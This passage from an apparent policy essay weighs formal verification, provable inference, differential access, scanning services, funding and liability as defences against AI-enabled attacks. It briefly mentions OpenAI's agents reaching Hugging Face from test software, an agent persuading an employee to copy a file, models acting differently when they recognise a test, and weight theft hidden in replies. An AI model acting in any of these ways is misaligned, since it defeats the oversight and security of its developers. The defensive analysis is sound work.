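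Amazon could then compare the verified version's speed with the old one's, install it on a few servers, watch for faults and extend it to the rest. New virtual machines would start on the verified version, while existing ones would stay on the old version until they shut down. Customers wouldn't have to do anything, and most would never know about the change.

Suppose attackers are ready after six months, the proof takes a year and the rollout takes three months. The average exposure is

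(12 − 6) + 3/2 = 7.5 months.

If better AI cut the time needed for the proof to six months, Firecracker's exposure would fall by 80%, to 1.5 months. For infusion pumps in hospitals with a five-year rollout, the same reduction in proof time would cut exposure only from 36 months to 30.

Amazon would also have to update the proof whenever it changed the code. Verifying only the design, as Amazon's engineers have done for other systems, would take less work. This can catch mistakes in the rules for separating customers, but not code that breaks those rules.

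A cloud company has some commercial reason to verify its software. Amazon's engineers found that verification gave them the confidence to try aggressive optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky. Verification therefore doesn't have to result in the slow programs that put people off CompCert.

A verified Firecracker would protect Amazon's customers from one another, but not from flaws in their own programs. An attacker who finds a flaw in a hospital's booking site can steal the hospital's records without escaping the virtual machine. Hospitals that run their own servers would gain nothing. A proof of KVM would protect more people, because Google and Oracle also use it in their clouds, but it would cost nine times as much by the formula.

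### Labs that verify their own systems

The argument from slow diffusion is much weaker when a lab verifies its own systems. The lab has the model that writes the proof, the code that needs it and the servers that will run the result, so it doesn't have to persuade a volunteer maintainer or take a pump away from a patient. Anthropic fixed many internal flaws with the help of its short training delay, which makes a rollout of weeks or months plausible for much of a lab's software.

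A lab's most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes early research on protecting them. Most of the software that runs the model has no access to the unencrypted weights. A small program called a loader, running in its own virtual machine, decrypts them and passes them to the AI chips. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed. A separate server gives it the decryption keys only after receiving cryptographic evidence that the machine is running the approved software.

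This design is well suited to formal verification because a proof about the small loader would cover the most important part, while engineers could keep changing everything else. Anthropic doesn't claim to have such a proof, and it still relies on its cloud providers for the data centre's physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. A lab that wanted a complete guarantee would need its suppliers to verify their software too.

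Protecting a lab's weights can lengthen the attack lag, though it doesn't shorten a hospital's rollout. If a spy stole the weights and attackers had them after one month instead of six, the average exposure in the model's starting case would rise from 27 months to 32. Preventing the theft would spare each hospital about five months of exposure without any action on its part.

Verification could also strengthen the barriers around the lab's own agents. A proof that test software can't open outside connections would address the route OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face, provided the specification listed every connection the machine could make. The proof would not stop an agent from persuading an employee to copy a file to another machine.

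### What provable inference establishes

An intruder or dishonest supplier might also replace the model that answers customers or alter its replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a way to detect this. Inference is the computation that turns a prompt into a reply. The prototype, FlashProve, first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights. For each reply, it then produces a cryptographic proof that those weights generated the text. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

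The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one high-end AI chip could prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load.

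At that price nobody would prove every reply, but a lab looking for intruders could check a random sample. Checking one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to its computing bill. If an intruder altered n replies without knowing which ones the lab would check, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This is about 63% for 1,000 altered replies and 95% for 3,000. An intruder who altered only a few important replies would probably escape.

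FlashProve also uses the kind of formal verification discussed here. The team proved in Lean that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones except with negligible probability, and reveals nothing about the weights. It also proved that a slow checker written in Lean accepts only claims the theorem covers. A faster checker, written in C++, agreed with the Lean one on every test proof, but nobody has proved that it always will. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so people have to compare them by hand.

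None of the program that produces the proofs has been formally verified. This matters more for secrecy than for detecting false claims, because a bug in the program might leak information about the weights, whereas a correct checker will reject false claims whoever made them.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Systems like FlashProve prove a version of the model that computes with whole numbers, while commercial servers use approximate decimal arithmetic. Small rounding differences can accumulate until the two versions produce different words, and an honest server then can't produce a proof. A failed check would therefore not be clear evidence of an intruder. Song has built a competing system, but other researchers can test the objection.

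Song's alternative does not change the server's arithmetic and proves a random sample of steps from each reply. If a provider falsified half of the work, each randomly chosen step would have an even chance of exposing it. The chance of passing 105 of these checks is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, so even with 2⁶⁴ attempts the provider would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing. But the default settings allow a provider to falsify just under half of the work on every reply. Lowering the limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation.

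That tolerance is a serious weakness against a thief who changes the output very little. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who controls a lab's server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. Checking that the model could properly have produced each reply limits how much the attacker can hide in it. Song's method isn't guaranteed to catch small changes to the output, so a lab worried about this kind of theft would need a stricter check.

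None of these systems proves that a model behaves well. If Llama 4 Maverick wrote a program to attack a hospital, FlashProve could produce a valid proof that the model had written it. The proof can show that the model in use is the one that outside testers examined. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from a meeting on AI verification, describes this use as technically feasible and commercially useful. But the testers may have missed something, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test.

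According to the workshop, the technique also helps labs detect insiders who tamper with a model, which gives labs their own reason to adopt it. That makes adoption more likely without a law. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists two uses for regulators: confirming that a company's chips are serving customers, as a rule on the pace of AI development might require, and checking that the company serves only approved models. A regulator would also need to know how many chips the company owns, since proofs from some chips don't show what the others are doing.

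The prototype is far from everyday use at a frontier lab. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while an agent working for hours may read and write millions. *Sable*, a rival system, proves the exact computation of open-weight models, but its proofs reveal information about the weights. *Sable* (2026) estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

### Differential access

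Restricting a new model to selected defenders increases their head start. Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write that they proposed something very similar in May 2025, in the report where they coined the term "differential access". They intended the term to cover keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers and helping defenders use protective ones, not just letting some people use a model early. Their aim was to make the gap between attackers and defenders as wide as possible.

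Restricting access to a model buys time but doesn't fix vulnerable systems. A hospital with early access still needs people who can supervise the model, money to pay them and enough knowledge of its own systems to install changes without disrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon call this knowledge a "trust layer" and say that it takes time to develop. Glasswing's first partners already had it, but most hospitals, water companies and port authorities don't, because they can't compete with banks for security staff.

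Ee and Kraprayoon therefore propose that governments choose which defenders to help first, developers turn general models into tools for particular workplaces, and engineers take those tools to the people who need them. They suggest that governments look for providers with many customers, such as cloud companies and the security firms that monitor other organisations' networks, because a better tool at one such firm can protect thousands of customers. Governments would also give priority to services whose failure causes immediate and widespread harm, such as power and water.

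Tools have to be tested before anyone trusts them near patients or turbines. Ee and Kraprayoon want national laboratories to build digital twins, which simulate a plant's control systems, so that engineers can see whether a fix would stop a pump without risking a real one. This could shorten the rollout considerably where fear of disruption is the main cause of delay, but it wouldn't help much with a device whose manufacturer has closed.

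The third proposal is to send engineers to work inside organisations that can't hire their own. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If two engineers spent three months at each, the programme would need

6,000 × 2 × 0.25 = 3,000 engineer-years.

That is 600 engineers for five years, or 3,000 engineers for one year. At $200,000 per engineer-year, it would cost $600 million. These figures are illustrative, and three months may be far too short for a large hospital. Still, a government that considers the threat urgent could plausibly afford the total. Finding 3,000 people with the right skills would probably be harder than finding the money.

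Restricted access also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that it delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with the best AI and those without it. Its benefit also lasts only until attackers obtain similar AI. Ee and Kraprayoon assumed that open-weight models were about eight months behind the best models, but British government testers have since found a shorter gap in security skills.

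### Free scanning, free proofs and help with fitting them

Anthropic launched a free scanning service for open-source projects in October 2026. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000. By 2 November its models had found nearly 9,000 more, while reviewers had checked only a few hundred more.

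Projects that join the service, called OSS Scanner, get the model's reports without waiting for a person to check them. The reports include proposed fixes, according to Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. This shortens the part of P before a maintainer hears about a flaw. If the unreviewed reports were as accurate as the reviewed ones, only about one in 17 would be a false alarm. If curl's experience were more typical, maintainers would waste much of their time on false alarms.

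*OSS Scanner*, Anthropic's guide for maintainers, says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. New projects usually don't qualify. The service therefore leaves out the overwhelmed volunteers who are the main cause of delay, which is reasonable because sending them more reports would make things worse.

In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, or about 16 each (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). That is a manageable number, but checking the findings takes reviewers, and doing the same for the thousands of projects that other software depends on would take far more of them.

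Free proofs could reduce the number of future reports. Theorem, which worked with Anthropic on the crash proofs for 123 libraries, has a programme for open-source projects called OSS Verify. A project that accepts a proof doesn't have to produce it. But a maintainer still has to review any code changes the agents made to complete the proof, and somebody has to redo the proof for later versions. Offering to maintain the proof for several years would help volunteers more than offering only the first proof.

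AI agents might also help people adopt verified software after the proof is finished. For example, an agent could write an adapter that takes the calls programs now make to OpenSSL and passes them to miTLS, a verified encryption library. It could then send both libraries the same recorded traffic, compare the results and correct the adapter until the results matched. The adapter would need its own proof, or attackers would look for flaws there instead.

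*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will help with this kind of fitting, as well as with building the verified code on different platforms and updating proofs as programs change. The best evidence so far is indirect and comes from the agents that translated CompCert into Lean, a similarly laborious conversion of existing work. The essay also predicts that start-ups and new projects will adopt such methods more easily than organisations with old code or critical equipment.

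### Public money, purchasing rules and liability

Governments and foundations can pay to verify widely used free software, which has a free-rider problem. Suppose verifying a library costs $10 million and saves each of 10,000 companies $5,000. Together the companies would save $50 million, but none would spend $10 million to save $5,000, and each would prefer to wait for somebody else to pay. AI makes verification cheaper, but the problem remains unless the cost falls so far that a single user is willing to cover it.

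Ee and Kraprayoon report that UPGRADE, a programme run by the American health research agency ARPA-H, is already investing more than $40 million in software for hospitals that finds and patches flaws automatically. Equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff are taking part, and one team is building a digital twin of an entire hospital. The programme addresses delays in testing and installation, which better proofs do not shorten. But $40 million is about a fifteenth of the cost of sending engineers to every hospital in the earlier example, and it covers developing the tools but not installing them everywhere.

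Governments are also large customers. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments promise in advance to buy security tools that meet a stated standard, so that companies can invest in building them with more confidence. A similar promise could create a market for verified software. The buyer would have to name the properties it wanted proved, though, because a supplier could otherwise prove something trivial and sell the product as "formally verified", as with the pump that never delivers any drug.

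Other customers benefit from such a rule only if they use the same products as the government. A hospital might get a verified operating system this way, but probably not a verified pump, unless public hospitals or health insurers adopted the rule too.

Laws can require security from every seller in a market. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to take care over the security of the components in their digital products. OpenSSF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source security, explains how attestations can help companies show this. Attestations are statements about who has checked a piece of software and how. A proof that anyone can recheck would be an unusually strong attestation, but the Act doesn't require proofs, so most companies will probably choose cheaper evidence. The Act also exempts medical devices, which have separate European rules, and most of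 its requirements don't apply to equipment already in use.

Liability rules work by changing who pays for an attack. Suppose a verified update would cost a pump maker $2 million, and without it there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $50 million of damage. The expected damage over five years is

5 × 0.01 × $50 million = $2.5 million,

so the update is worth making. But if hospitals and patients bear 90% of the damage, the maker expects to lose only $250,000 and has no financial reason to spend $2 million. A law that made the manufacturer pay the full cost would reverse the decision.

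Liability has less effect where the maker has gone out of business or where nobody can prove which flaw the attacker used. It could also do harm, because a volunteer who faced lawsuits over free software might stop publishing it, and a manufacturer might end support for old pumps sooner to limit its risk. Lawmakers can exempt volunteers and set minimum support periods, but it takes years to pass such laws and for companies to comply, while public money can reach hospitals sooner.

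### The organisations served last

Almost all of these proposals help large, well-staffed organisations first. Amazon can verify Firecracker, Anthropic can protect its own weights, and an established open-source project can join a scanning service. Schools, small hospitals and family firms have old equipment and few or no security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will solve this, because security companies have little incentive to design products for many small customers with different needs.

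Such organisations have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. Cheap AI agents weaken that protection, and better security elsewhere may weaken it further. Suppose criminals make 100 attacks a month, choosing each target at random from 1,000 organisations. If 900 become too hard to attack and the criminals move on to the other 100, each of those will face ten times as many attacks on average. Some criminals would probably give up instead, since small organisations can't pay large ransoms, but the unprotected organisations could still end up worse off.

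Protection could spread faster through the large suppliers that small organisations already depend on. A school that keeps its email and records with a cloud company gets most security improvements without employing anyone to install them. Protection can therefore reach a small school before it reaches a large hospital that runs its own servers. The school would still be vulnerable to stolen passwords and to flaws in any old machines it keeps on site.

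Moving more services to the cloud would extend this benefit but would also make more people depend on the same few companies. A faulty update or an undiscovered flaw at one of them could affect thousands of schools and hospitals at once, as the CrowdStrike failure did in 2024. Verification reduces the risk from flaws the specification covers, and installing updates in stages reduces the risk from the rest.

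A second reply is that protecting the most dangerous targets first is the best use of limited time. A successful attack on a regional power grid could harm every school and hospital in the area, so securing the grid helps them too. That is a sound reason for the order, but it does little to help a hospital whose own pumps are under attack. Of these measures, only Ee and Kraprayoon's embedded engineers are designed mainly for such places, and they are also the hardest to provide in large numbers.
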